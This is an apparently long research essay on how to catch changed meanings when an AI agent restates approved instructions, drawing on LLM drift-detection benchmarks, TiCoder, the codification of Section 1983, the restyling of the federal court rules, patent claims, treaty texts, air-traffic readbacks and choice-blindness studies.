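Ahir generated 300 requirements from templates, 30 for each of ten engineering fields. A program then produced 890 variants, of which 142 were faithful paraphrases and 748 had changed meanings.

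One method uses fixed rules to break each requirement into parts, such as who acts, how strong the obligation is, and which numbers and conditions apply. It then compares the parts. A second method has a language model find parts the rules miss. The simplest method that uses a model shows it the approved and restated requirements with six worked examples, then asks for a verdict. Another gives the model both texts and the differences the rules found. The most elaborate divides the work among eight agents, including a critic and a final judge.

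The table gives two scores. F1 combines the share of drifted versions that a method catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The Matthews correlation also counts correctly accepted paraphrases. It is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect verdicts. The first row is a calculation for comparison.

| Method | F1 | Matthews correlation | Time for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "changed" | 0.913 | 0 | none |
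| Fixed rules | 0.898 | 0.474 | 0.1 seconds |
| Fixed rules, with a model filling gaps | 0.918 | 0.501 | 181 minutes |
| One model call with six examples | 0.983 | 0.888 | 17 minutes |
| Model call with the rules' findings | 0.926 | 0.411 | 27 minutes |
| Eight-agent process, using fixed rules only | 0.898 | 0.474 | 0.2 seconds |

The F1 scores are inflated because 84 percent of the variants had drifted. A judge that rejects every variant gets a higher F1 score than the fixed rules. The Matthews correlation shows more clearly that the single model call was best.

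Ahir concludes that adding agents does not necessarily help, but the evidence is incomplete. The published scores for the eight-agent process cover only the version without a language model. The method that combined a model with the rules' findings was also at a disadvantage, because about 200 of its cases fell back to the rules after the model provider limited requests.

The single call detected more than 91 percent of the changes in every category. The fixed rules caught 95 percent of reversals, such as a missing "not", but only 65 percent of omissions and 55 percent of replacements, where one thing was swapped for another. Some categories are small, with only 19 omissions and 11 replacements, and the test has no separate category for dropped exceptions.

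On 805 pairs of ordinary sentences with very similar wording, the single call's correlation fell to 0.451. Adding the fixed rules' findings raised it only to 0.459, since these sentences contain few numbers, units or obligations.

A third test produced correlations of about 0.1 or less, but it is a poor test of drift because it labels a pair unchanged whenever the second sentence follows from the first. "An animal is asleep" follows from "a dog is asleep", but the two do not mean the same thing. The single call raised 343 false alarms on 700 pairs and missed no changed pairs. Many of those alarms may have been correct if an unchanged pair must have the same meaning.

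All the model results come from GPT-4o-mini, which is old by late 2026 standards, and Ahir did not measure how well people do on the same requirements. The templates are also cleaner than real documents. The results support using a model to flag suspicious changes in short requirements, but not letting it approve changes without human review.

### Asking the user about a case

None of these methods can choose between two reasonable readings of the approved text. Lahiri's *intent formalization* tries to turn what the user wants into something a computer can check, such as a few tests, a condition that every result must meet, or a complete formal specification. The user can start with tests for the points most likely to cause misunderstanding and add more only where the risk justifies it.

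Even experts can overlook a gap in a formal specification. In one of Lahiri's examples, a program has to find the elements shared by two lists. GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring the result to have no duplicates and to contain only elements found in both lists. Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

An automatic check found the gap by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. A good specification accepts that result and rejects an empty list. The check needs correct outputs to start from, and when the request is ambiguous, the user has to supply them.

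TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, gets them by asking about concrete cases:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and tests from the user's request.
2. The system looks for an input on which the candidates give different outputs.
3. It shows the user the input with a proposed output, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".
4. It discards candidates that conflict with the answer and looks for another disagreement.

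The second step is similar to differential fuzzing, but there is no trusted original program to supply the right output.

Suppose a model turns the archiving rule into four programs. They differ in whether they count a record's age from its creation or its last change, and in whether "legal hold" covers only court-ordered holds or also those imposed by the company's lawyers.

| Record | Creation, any hold | Last change, any hold | Creation, court holds only | Last change, court holds only |
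|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: created 12 years ago, never changed, no hold | archive | archive | archive | archive |
| B: created 9 years ago, changed 2 years ago, no hold | archive | leave | archive | leave |
| C: created 12 years ago, never changed, frozen by company lawyers | leave | leave | archive | archive |

All four programs archive record A, so asking about it would not narrow the choice. The system instead shows the user record B and asks whether the agent should archive it. If the user says no, the two programs that count from creation are ruled out. The system then asks about record C, which only one of the remaining two programs archives. If the user says no again, the only program left is the one that counts from the last change and respects every hold. The user has settled both questions without reading code or defining "legal hold".

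A yes-or-no question is guaranteed to eliminate at most half of the possible readings, so distinguishing 32 readings takes at least five questions in the worst case. Splitting the readings evenly is efficient but not always best. If only one of the 32 would delete the original files, a question about deletion is worth asking early, even though it may eliminate only that reading. Lahiri calls for ways to rank questions by how many errors they would prevent.

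In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that participants evaluated correctly from 40 to 84 percent. The developers also reported less mental effort, and most preferred using the system. But the study was small and used short benchmark problems, so it doesn't show that the method would work for a long plan whose steps affect each other.

Asking about cases also spares users from reading formal specifications, as do Astrogator's near-English queries. An experiment with signal temporal logic found that people often misjudge such specifications. A query can cover many situations at once, while an answer about record B settles only what that record shows. The two approaches could be combined by showing a few difficult cases beside the query.

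Whether a user notices an error can depend on which cases they see. Councilman and colleagues describe generated code meant to set a variable called "key" in a configuration file. The code looked for any line beginning with those three letters, so it could overwrite a different variable called "keys". A user who sees the result for a file containing only "key" will approve it, but the result for a file containing both variables exposes the error.

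The system can find such a file only if at least one candidate program handles it differently, so if every program makes the same mistake, the user gets no question. For example, all four archiving programs might notify the data office one second before deleting a file. The company may have wanted the notice to leave enough time to object, but no record in the table would reveal the problem. Someone who knows how the data office works has to suggest the case.

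Once the user has answered, the team can keep the cases as permanent tests in the baseline. If a later restatement causes the agent to archive record C, the test will fail and the team can ask whether anyone approved the change.

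## How do lawmakers and courts decide whether a rewritten law has changed?

An engineer who keeps a baseline can always compare a new version with the old one, but a legislature that rewrites a statute often repeals the old text when it adopts the new one. A court that later finds a difference between the two has to decide which to follow.

*Codification* is the re-enactment of existing statutes in an organized and usually shorter form. Congress passes laws one at a time, and the official record, the Statutes at Large, prints them by date. A code arranges the laws in force by subject and leaves out whatever later laws have replaced. Drafters have to reword the statutes to do this, but they normally may not change the law.

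In 1866, Congress asked three lawyers to produce the first official code. Jaicomo and Nelson estimate in *Section 1983 (Still) Displaces Qualified Immunity* (2026) that the three lawyers cut more than 13,000 pages of statutes to fewer than 2,700. A congressional committee decided that the draft changed too much and hired another lawyer, Thomas Durant, who spent nine months removing changes of substance. The House then held special evening sessions to look for any that remained. According to Sullivan's *A Textualist Response to Two Texts* (2025), the Senate passed the bill in forty minutes. The resulting code, the Revised Statutes of 1874, repealed the laws it replaced. Readers found 69 errors while the book was being printed and another 183 over the next few years.

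### The missing clause in Section 1983

One of the rewritten laws was the first section of the Civil Rights Act of 1871. Congress passed the Act because Southern states were committing or tolerating violence against Black people and their allies. The section, now known as Section 1983, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights.

The 1871 text made these officials liable despite any contrary state "law, statute, ordinance, regulation, custom, or usage". The 1874 text omits this *notwithstanding clause* and contains two additions.

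| 1871 text | 1874 text | How courts have read the 1874 text |
|---|---|---|
| Officials are liable despite contrary state law, custom or usage | No such clause | Officials keep some defences from the common law |
| Covers rights under the Constitution | Covers rights under the Constitution "and laws" | People can also sue over rights in federal statutes |
| Covers people acting under state law | Covers people acting under state or territorial law | The section applies in territories too |

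Courts have therefore given effect to both additions, even though the revision was meant to change nothing.

The omission became important in *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), a case about clergymen whom police had arrested at a segregated bus terminal in Mississippi. The Supreme Court held that the officers could avoid liability if they had acted in good faith and with probable cause. This defence came from judge-made common law. The shorter text did not mention defences, and the Court presumed that Congress would have said so if it had wanted to abolish established ones. In 1982, the Court turned the defence into modern *qualified immunity*. Officials now usually escape liability unless they violated "clearly established" law, which in practice tends to require an earlier court decision on very similar facts.

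*Qualified Immunity's Flawed Foundation* (2023), by the law professor Alexander Reinert, drew attention to the missing clause. Reinert argues that Congress was explicit after all, because the clause's words "custom or usage" included the common law. A senator who opposed the bill in 1871 understood them that way. If Reinert is right, state common-law defences cannot limit liability under the 1871 text.

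The clause had been in print all along. Jaicomo and Nelson list at least eleven Supreme Court majority opinions that quoted or discussed it, and the clergymen's brief in *Pierson* mentioned it. The Revised Statutes cite the 1871 Act in the margin beside the shortened section. Keeping the original text and linking to it, as a requirements engineer would, did not ensure that anyone compared the two versions when it mattered.

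The Supreme Court still applies qualified immunity. In March 2026, it protected a Vermont police officer who had used a painful wristlock to remove a protester from the state capitol (Bloomberg Government, *Justices Reverse Appeals Court on Qualified Immunity for Officer*, 2026). In July, the Beacon Center of Tennessee (2026) filed a brief urging the Court to hear *Hershey v. City of Bossier* and abandon the doctrine.

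### Whether the omission changed anything

Reinert considers the omission an error made for unclear reasons. Jaicomo and Nelson argue that it was deliberate and harmless. They explain that courts in the early nineteenth century often stretched or narrowed new statutes to fit existing law, so legislatures added notwithstanding clauses to make courts apply the new words as written. Codifiers could drop such a clause to save space because it only reinforced what the rest of the statute already required.

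There is good evidence that the revisers omitted the clause deliberately. They removed nearly identical clauses from the civil rights acts of 1866 and 1870, so they probably did not overlook this one. They also had orders to add a note wherever they proposed a change of substance, and they added none here.

The best evidence for the claim that the omission was harmless comes from New Hampshire. An 1840 statute there made railroads liable for fires started by their engines, despite any "law, usage or custom to the contrary". A revision soon removed those words, but for decades the state's courts continued to deny railroads the usual common-law defences. This shows that judges of the period in at least one state could read a shortened statute as unchanged.

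Other evidence is weaker. In 1968, the Supreme Court called the loss of a similar clause from the 1866 act "immaterial", but that case was about whether private sellers could refuse to sell a house to a Black buyer, not about officials' defences. In 1883, the Court had called a clause of this kind "very important". Congress also restored one that the revisers had cut from a bankruptcy law. Jaicomo and Nelson take this as a sign that Congress was checking the revisers' work, but it also suggests that Congress did not consider every such clause superfluous. Neither of them is neutral, because both work at the Institute for Justice, where Jaicomo leads a project on official immunity.

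The clause may also have meant less than Reinert thinks. It covered "any such law", which might refer only to the state law under which the official had acted. On that reading, an officer could not use a state segregation law as an excuse but could still plead good faith. Sullivan objects that this would make the clause redundant, because the section already covers officials acting under state law. Jaicomo and Nelson cannot easily make the same objection, because they argue that the clause was redundant.

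Deleting words can mislead later readers even if it was harmless to those who knew why the words were there. Lawyers in 1874 may have understood "every person" who violates these rights "shall be liable" to exclude defences with or without the clause. By 1967, few readers knew the old convention, and the Court treated the shorter text as leaving the matter open. Removing emphasis from an instruction to an agent can have a similar effect. "Never delete a held record, whatever anyone tells you" forbids the same deletions as "never delete a held record", but an agent given only the shorter version may be more likely to assume that a manager can make exceptions.

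### Which of two texts a court should follow

The Supreme Court has long presumed that codifying a law does not change its effect unless Congress clearly expresses a change, and it repeated this rule in *Finley v. United States* (1989). Barbara Finley, whose husband and children had died in a plane crash, was suing the federal government and wanted to add a city and a power company as defendants. The original statute gave federal courts power over "any claim against the United States", and a 1948 revision replaced this with "civil actions on claims against the United States". A civil action can include several defendants, so the new wording might have helped her. The Court treated the new wording as an update in terminology and ruled against her.

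The presumption can override fairly plain words. *Cass v. United States* (1974) concerned a payment for military reservists released involuntarily after at least five years of service. The original law rounded six months or more up to a full year, but only when calculating the amount. The codified version applied the rounding to the whole subsection, so a reservist with four years and seven months of service would qualify. The Court followed the original law, under which that reservist would not.

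Under the opposite rule, the enacted code controls. Once Congress enacts a title of the United States Code, federal law makes its text "legal evidence" of the law in every court, and the enacting bill repeals the original statutes. Some lower courts therefore refuse to look at the older text. This protects people who rely on the code. It would be unfair for them to lose a case because of different wording in a statute that Congress had repealed.

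Congress barely checks the codification bills it enacts. An office of about thirteen lawyers prepares them. One bill, for a title on national parks, was 187 pages long and had a 105-page committee report. Sullivan notes that the last five codification bills passed without a committee hearing or any votes against them. These bills declare that the new text conforms to the "policy, intent, and purpose" of the original, but a court cannot give effect to that declaration if it never looks at the original.

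Sullivan proposes a two-step compromise. A court should start with the codified text and stop there if the meaning is clear, even if the codifiers changed that meaning. If the text is ambiguous or silent on the question, the court should not adopt a reading that contradicts the original. The table shows how the three rules apply to her two park examples, *Cass* and Section 1983, assuming that Reinert reads the missing clause correctly.

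| What the codifiers changed | No change presumed | Code controls | Sullivan's two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No vehicles in the park, except on Sundays" loses its exception | Cars allowed on Sundays | No cars on Sundays | No cars on Sundays |
| A ban on "vehicles, such as cars, trucks, bicycles, or scooters" loses "scooters" | No scooters | Unclear | No scooters |
| Rounding now applies to the whole subsection on reservists' pay | No payment after four years and seven months | Payment | Payment, if the new text is clear |
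| Section 1983 loses its notwithstanding clause | No state common-law defences | Unclear | No state common-law defences |

Sullivan's rule is consistent with both the code's legal status and the promise that its meaning has not changed. But it doesn't help in the Sunday case, because "No vehicles in the park" is clear. Dropping an exception often leaves a clear sentence, so a judge who consults the original only when the restatement seems unclear will miss many dropped exceptions. The result also depends on what counts as clear. Judges disagree about that, and some have begun to consult language models on the question. Sullivan treats Section 1983 as silent about immunity, but she acknowledges that the words "every person" and "shall be liable" could be enough to exclude it.

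The presumption against change is the best of the three for judging an agent's restatements, because it protects the person who approved the original and may never have examined the new wording. The argument for following the code assumes that a legislature has formally replaced the old text and that the public has relied on the new one. Neither is usually true of a summary that an agent writes for itself.

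### Rewriting the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure

Preventing these disputes is easier than settling them a century later. Between 1991 and 2024, committees of judges, lawyers and professors rewrote all five sets of federal court rules in plainer English, aiming to leave their substance unchanged. Kimble, one of the drafting experts, describes the process in *Redrafting All the Federal Court Rules* (2025). The new Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern most non-criminal cases in federal trial courts, took effect in 2007.

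The old civil rules had accumulated many small inconsistencies. For example, they used "for cause shown", "upon cause shown", "for good cause" and "for good cause shown". Anyone replacing these with a single phrase had to decide whether the differences meant anything.

The drafting experts wrote the first version of each set. A law professor specializing in the subject then listed every change that might affect the substance, and the experts revised the draft. The text went through two levels of committee review and a period of public comment before final approval. Memos on the first seven civil rules ran to 30 or 40 pages each.

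The committees followed an unusual rule for disagreements. If a change affected only style, the drafting experts' version prevailed, even if committee members disliked it. But if even a small minority of members thought a change was substantive, their view usually prevailed.

A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose each of five members independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing a particular change in meaning. The chance that at least three notice it is 16 percent, but the chance that at least one does is 83 percent. The drawback is more false rejections. If each member wrongly objects to 5 percent of harmless edits, a majority will object to about 0.1 percent of them, but at least one member will object to 23 percent. The real benefit is also smaller than calculated, because members with similar training tend to miss the same things. Even so, a second meaning is worth checking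 when only one reader sees it. The majority may be too confident, because people tend to overestimate how many others read a contract as they do.

The committees also kept some familiar phrases, such as "no genuine issue as to any material fact", because lawyers attached much importance to the exact words. When the committees could not tell what an ambiguous passage meant, they kept the ambiguity. One rule allowed a new trial for any reason for which courts had "heretofore" granted one. "Heretofore" could mean before the rule was first adopted in the 1930s or before the present case. The committee kept the word because replacing it with a date would have decided a question it had no authority to decide in a style revision.

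The committee thought some changes of substance were worth making anyway, and published them separately on what it called the "Style-Substance Track". One such change required lawyers to add an e-mail address when they signed court papers. Without this track, the committee would have had to abandon small improvements or present them as rewording. An agent that finds a flaw in its instructions could likewise propose the correction separately from the restatement.

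### Reviewers who had not seen the drafters' reasons

When the committee published its draft civil rules in 2005, the law professor Stephen Burbank and the lawyer Gregory Joseph organized an independent review. They recruited eleven professors and ten practising lawyers without regard to their views on the project (Burbank and Joseph, 2005, *Restyled Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*). Most worked in pairs, one professor with one lawyer, and each team took a group of rules. The teams looked for edits that definitely changed the meaning and edits that someone could reasonably argue had changed it.

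The organizers did not give the teams the drafters' working papers because they wanted to avoid *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one hears. The teams read only two general documents about the project's aims and methods. A reviewer who has read a drafter's explanation of an edit may see only the intended meaning, while most lawyers and judges will read the rule without the explanation. Burbank and Joseph accepted that the committee would already have answered some of their questions, but they thought the wording might still be a problem if a careful new reader had the same question.

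The table shows four of the edits that the reviewers challenged and the wording that took effect in 2007.

| Old wording | Published draft | Reviewers' concern | Adopted in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "written stipulation" | "stipulation" | Needless disputes, even if the meaning is the same | The parties may "stipulate", with no mention of writing |
| A person "has no known address" | The person's "address is unknown" | May require less effort to find the address | "has no known address" |
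| The judge gives the jury "explanation and instruction" | The judge must "instruct" the jury | The deletion changes the meaning | "instructions and explanations" |
| "dwelling house or usual place of abode" | "dwelling or usual place of abode" | May suggest two different places where papers can be left | "dwelling or usual place of abode" |

A stipulation is an agreement between the parties, for example to hold a deposition on a different day. Suppose two lawyers agree to this by telephone and one later denies it. The agreement did not count under the old wording because nobody had written it down, but a court could enforce it under the new wording. The edit concerning addresses could also matter if a person's address is easy to find but the other party has not looked for it. That party could say that the address "is unknown", but would find it harder to claim that the person "has no known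 address".

The committee restored the old meaning in two of the four cases and kept its own wording in the other two. The reviewers also objected to the draft's change from "cost of litigation" to "litigation costs", and the final rules use the original phrase. The committee received comments from other people too, so the final text does not show how much this review influenced it.

For the edits it kept, the committee relied partly on its official notes, where it wrote that the restyling changes are "intended to be stylistic only". A judge could conclude from such a note that a stipulation must still be in writing. But a lawyer who reads only the rule will find no such requirement, and Burbank and Joseph warned that not everyone uses the notes to interpret the rules.

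More reviewers opposed the project than supported it. The opponents thought a careful search had found serious problems and that there must be many more. Burbank and Joseph expected the costs to far outweigh the benefits. Kimble reports that these fears were unjustified, because only a few of the thousands of rewritten provisions have needed adjustment.

One adjustment was to the rule on *summary judgment*, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the important facts are not in genuine dispute. Before 2007, the rule provided that judgment "shall" be given. The restyled version used "should", because the courts had recognized some discretion to let a case go to trial. Critics argued that "should" weakened the rule, but "must" might have removed the discretion altogether. In 2010, the committee restored "shall". Kimble, who wanted to eliminate "shall", calls its one remaining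 use in the civil rules a "glaring exception". The reviewers had warned about this kind of substitution, although their examples came from other rules.

Kimble's evidence suggests that the restyling did no great damage, but it does not show that the rules' meaning stayed the same everywhere. Counting later amendments misses any changes that courts accepted, lawyers worked around or nobody noticed, as well as the time people spent arguing over wording that the committee never amended. Kimble is also judging a project he worked on for more than twenty years.

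### When an amended patent counts as the same

Patent law has a test for deciding whether a rewritten text is the same as the original. A patent's *claims* are the sentences that define what other people may not make, use or sell without permission. An owner can sometimes correct them after the patent is granted. The owner can still recover damages for infringement before the correction if the corrected claims are the same as the originals, but otherwise generally loses those damages, because competitors were entitled to rely on the claims as published.

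The statute originally required the old and new claims to be "identical". In *Seattle Box v. Industrial Crating & Packing* (1984), the federal appeals court for patent cases interpreted this to mean "without substantive change". The patent covered a way of bundling pipes with wooden spacer blocks. The original claims required the height of the blocks to be "greater than" the diameter of the pipe, and the owner changed this to "substantially equal to or greater than". If the pipe is ten inches across, a block exactly ten inches high falls outside the original claim but inside the new one. The court held that the claims were not identical, so the competitor owed nothing for what it had done before the change. Congress has since amended the statute to read "substantially identical".

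The test depends on a claim's *scope*, the set of products or methods it covers, so an owner can reword a claim completely as long as its scope stays the same. The test therefore requires something close to equivalence, and refinement is not enough. In *Laitram v. NEC* (1998), Laitram owned a patent on a printing method and had limited its claims to "type quality" characters after the patent office rejected the original claims. The court held that narrowing the claims was also a substantive change, so Laitram could not recover damages for the period before the change.

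An earlier decision in the same dispute, from 1991, held that an amendment made to overcome a patent examiner's rejection does not always change a claim's scope. The trial court had assumed that it does, but the appeals court pointed out that an examiner might have misunderstood a claim that the new words only clarified. Judges therefore have to compare the scope of the two versions in light of the rest of the patent, earlier inventions and the exchanges with the patent office. In 1998, the court added that an amendment which turns a rejected claim into an acceptable one will rarely leave its scope unchanged, so the examiner's acceptance is strong evidence of a change, though judges must still make the comparison.

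### Laws with more than one original

Treaties often have official texts in several languages. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), all are equally authoritative unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that one prevails. Interpreters presume that the terms have the same meaning in every version. If the texts appear to differ and ordinary methods of interpretation do not resolve the difference, interpreters must choose the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's object and purpose.

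The International Court of Justice used this rule in the *LaGrand* case (2001). It had ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German national, but Arizona executed him anyway. The United States argued that such orders were not binding. The English text of the court's statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which could be read as advice, while the French text uses "doivent être prises" ("must be taken"). The court concluded that its orders were binding, because it could not do its job if the parties could ignore them and make its final judgment pointless.

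A second language helps because wording that is vague in one language may be precise in the other. Both versions are authoritative, so unlike in back-translation, neither can simply be used to correct the other. The comparison is less useful if one version was translated from the other, because the translator may have copied a mistake or settled an ambiguity without saying so.

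## How well do people notice a changed meaning?

A person who judges a restatement may remember the approved text, have it on the screen, or see only the restatement. Most research is about people who rely on memory or see a single text. An overseer who approves an AI agent's plan can usually display both versions, so not all of the results apply.

### Air traffic controllers and readbacks

Air traffic controllers routinely judge restatements. A controller tells a pilot by radio to turn, climb, slow down or change frequency, and the pilot repeats the instruction. If this *readback* is wrong, the controller should correct it at once. Because facilities record the conversations, researchers can count the pilots' errors and how many the controllers leave uncorrected.

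Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996), in *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, studied 48 hours of recordings from eight approach control facilities, which guide aircraft into and out of busy airports. They found 81 errors in pilots' readbacks of 9,409 messages, or less than 1 percent. Controllers left 32 of the 81 errors, or 40 percent, uncorrected. They let 16 of 29 wrong headings pass, but only 3 of 14 wrong altitudes.

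The 40 percent is a false approval rate, meaning the share of errors that went uncorrected. Only about one message in 300 ended with an uncorrected error, because pilots rarely made mistakes. An overseer who missed the same share would let more errors through if the agent were less reliable than a pilot. For example, if five of every 100 restatements changed the meaning, the overseer would wrongly approve two.

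How often air traffic controllers correct a pilot's wrong readback of an instruction depends on the type of control. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, report that controllers corrected 89 percent of wrong readbacks from aircraft en route between airports, 63 percent in airport towers, 60 percent in approach control and 50 percent on the frequencies for taxiing aircraft. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) report similar results for en route control in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City*. They found nine wrong readbacks among 1,169 instructions, and controllers corrected seven. Nine errors are too few to reliably estimate the share that controllers miss.

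### Why another study reports 92 percent

*The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) found much worse results in 52 hours of recordings from five of the busiest approach control facilities in the United States. Pilots made errors in about 6 percent of readbacks, and controllers did not correct 665 of the 723 errors.

The two studies defined errors differently. Cardosi and her colleagues counted an error when the pilot said something different from the instruction, such as another heading. Prinzo and her colleagues compared readbacks with the official phraseology and also counted missing or replaced words. By the second standard, a pilot who answers "turn left heading two one zero" with "two one zero" has made an error by omitting the word "heading". Omissions made up 461 of the 723 errors, and controllers corrected only eight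 of them. By a more lenient standard, the share of faulty readbacks falls from 6 to 1.3 percent.

The choice of standard matters even more in a second study by the same team, on en route control. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) classed 71 percent of readbacks as faulty, but only 4 percent contained substituted or transposed information. Most of the other faulty readbacks only left out a standard word, such as "point" in a radio frequency.

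Counting only the wrong numbers in the 2006 study allows a fairer comparison with the 1996 study. All three rows in the table are for approach control.

| Study | What counts as an error | Errors per 100 messages | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi and colleagues, 1996 | Different information | 0.9 | 32 of 81 (40%) |
| Prinzo and colleagues, 2006 | Different information, or missing or replaced words | 6.5 | 665 of 723 (92%) |
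| Same study, 2006 | Wrong numbers only | 1.1 | 90 of 128 (70%) |

The counting rule therefore explains most of the difference in how often pilots made errors, but only part of the difference in how often controllers left those errors uncorrected. Workload may explain some of the rest, because the 2006 recordings all came from periods of heavy traffic, while half of the 1996 recordings came from periods of moderate traffic.

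Controllers may also notice an error and decide not to correct it. According to Prinzo and colleagues, researchers who sit beside controllers often hear them whisper "close enough" after a wrong readback. A correction takes time on a crowded frequency, and the controller can watch the aircraft on radar and step in later. Controllers corrected 17 of 42 wrong radio frequencies but only 6 of 32 wrong headings, perhaps because a wrong turn shows up on radar, whereas a pilot who switches to the wrong frequency is out of contact.

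In *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017) had to decide which differences between an instruction and the pilot's readback should set off an alarm. A controller at Kennedy airport in New York told a pilot to turn right onto one taxiway and stop before another. The pilot's readback left out the right turn, and the controller did not object. The researchers suggest the turn was obvious because the pilot had confirmed the destination and there was no quicker way to get there. The controller was checking whether the aircraft would go to the right place, which is a looser standard than equivalence.

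The 40 and 70 percent figures are therefore upper limits on the share of errors that controllers failed to notice. The true share could be much lower, but recordings of the radio traffic aren't enough to determine it.

### Hearing what one expects to hear

Cardosi and colleagues studied 386 reports that pilots and controllers had voluntarily sent to a national safety database, to find out why people miss errors. The reports contain detailed accounts of what went wrong, but they don't show how common each type of error is, because people mostly report errors that had consequences.

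The researchers attribute missed readback errors mainly to expectation. More than 99 percent of readbacks are correct by their standard, so controllers expect to hear a correct one. Controllers may also be planning their next instruction while they listen. Experience does not stop people from hearing what they expect. One pilot wrote that after 27 years of flying, he was finding it easier to hear things in a clearance that weren't there.

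Extra listeners don't help much if they all expect the same thing. In one report, a crew expected runway 18 right because a controller had told them to and because of their recent flights into the airport. Another controller then cleared them for 18 left. The whole crew was wearing headsets, but the captain read back "18R" and they landed on that runway.

People who catch one error can still miss another. In one case, a controller told a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet and to begin a turn after passing 3,000. The pilot read back 13,000 and 2,000. The controller and a trainee caught the wrong altitude for the turn but missed the wrong altitude for the climb.

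In most of another 73 reports, the pilot read the instruction back correctly, but the controller had not said what they meant. One controller gave a heading of 200 degrees instead of 50 and the pilot repeated it, so comparing the two messages would show no difference. The readback still gave the controller a second chance to notice the mistake, just as an agent's restatement lets users reconsider what they asked for.

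Some overseers ask people to repeat a plan in their own words to show they have understood it. The recordings are a reason to do this in short pieces. In the 1996 study, messages with four or more pieces of information accounted for 26 percent of readbacks but 51 percent of the errors. In the 2006 study, which also counted omissions, the share of faulty readbacks rose from about 4 percent for messages on one topic to 26 percent for messages on four.

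### Memory for meaning and for wording

In *Recognition Memory for Syntactic and Semantic Aspects of Connected Discourse* (1967), Jacqueline Sachs tested what people remember of a sentence. Participants listened to short recorded passages, then heard one sentence from the passage again, either unchanged or altered, and had to say which. In one passage, a man sent a letter to Galileo. One altered version changed the meaning by having Galileo send the letter to the man. Others kept the meaning but changed the word order or turned the sentence from active to passive.

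When tested immediately after the sentence, people noticed changes in both meaning and form. After another 80 syllables of the passage, or about 27 seconds, they still usually noticed a changed meaning but could hardly detect a change in form.

This is somewhat encouraging for a judge who relies on memory. But swapping the sender and the receiver of a letter changes the whole event, and many of the changes that matter in an instruction are much smaller, such as replacing "older than seven years" with "at least seven years old". Someone may remember that the agent should archive old records but forget the exact cutoff. Sachs's participants also knew that a sentence might have changed, and had to decide about one sentence at a time.

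### Defending answers they never gave

People can miss even a complete reversal when they aren't expecting one. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked participants to rate how far they agreed with a list of moral statements. When participants turned back to the first page, a glued strip had come away and exposed reversed versions of two statements, with the ratings unchanged. For example, a statement that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale became a statement that it should be permitted to. The researchers then asked participants to read statements aloud and explain their ratings. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had just given.

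In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall and colleagues tested Swedish voters for *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that one's own choice has been changed. During a general election campaign, participants marked their positions on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The experimenters secretly replaced some of the answers to move each person into the opposite camp, then asked for explanations. Participants detected no more than 22 percent of the altered answers, and 92 percent of participants accepted the resulting overall political score.

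In later experiments, people noticed changes more often. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues reversed some of the political answers of 140 people, who corrected about half of the changes. *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019) found that 118 people corrected 58.4 percent of the changes.

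It isn't clear why these rates are so much higher than 22 percent. Participants in the 2018 experiment had to verify the altered answers, which might have made them more careful. But participants in the 2019 experiment had to give explanations, as in 2013, and they corrected even more of the changes. How strongly people felt about the issues may have mattered. In the 2019 study, people were more likely to correct a change if their original answer had been extreme. Their political awareness and enjoyment of difficult thinking did not predict corrections. If the 2013 participants gave more moderate answers, that could explain part of the gap, but the studies also differed in their issues, participants and procedures.

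Some participants may have accepted the opposite answer partly because they had no firm opinion. Others may have noticed the change and said nothing, like the controllers who whispered "close enough". Similarly, an overseer who cares strongly about deletion will probably notice a change to the deletion rule in an agent's plan, but may accept a change to a file format that matters only to another department.

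In the 2018 experiment, participants' attitudes also shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was larger among those who had given arguments for the altered answers, and a second experiment with 232 people confirmed the results. If instructions work the same way, users who approve a changed plan and explain why it makes sense may come to believe that they wanted it all along. In that case, checking with them later may not reveal the change, and the stored original is better evidence than their memory of what they first approved.

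### Reading a formal specification

Sometimes the person in charge sees only one text and has to decide whether it will produce the right behaviour. Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann tested how well people do this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023). STL is signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities such as position and speed may change over time. An STL rule might require a robot to stay at least two metres from a wall at all times and reach a door within 20 seconds.

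The 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods, looked at sets of STL rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. They judged whether an agent that followed the rules would stay safe and complete its task. They were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people.

Participants tended to call specifications valid, so they judged valid ones more accurately than invalid ones. In an approval process, this bias leads to false approvals. Participants were about as confident when wrong as when right, and those with formal methods experience were especially prone to overconfidence. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore be a poor way to choose which approvals to recheck.

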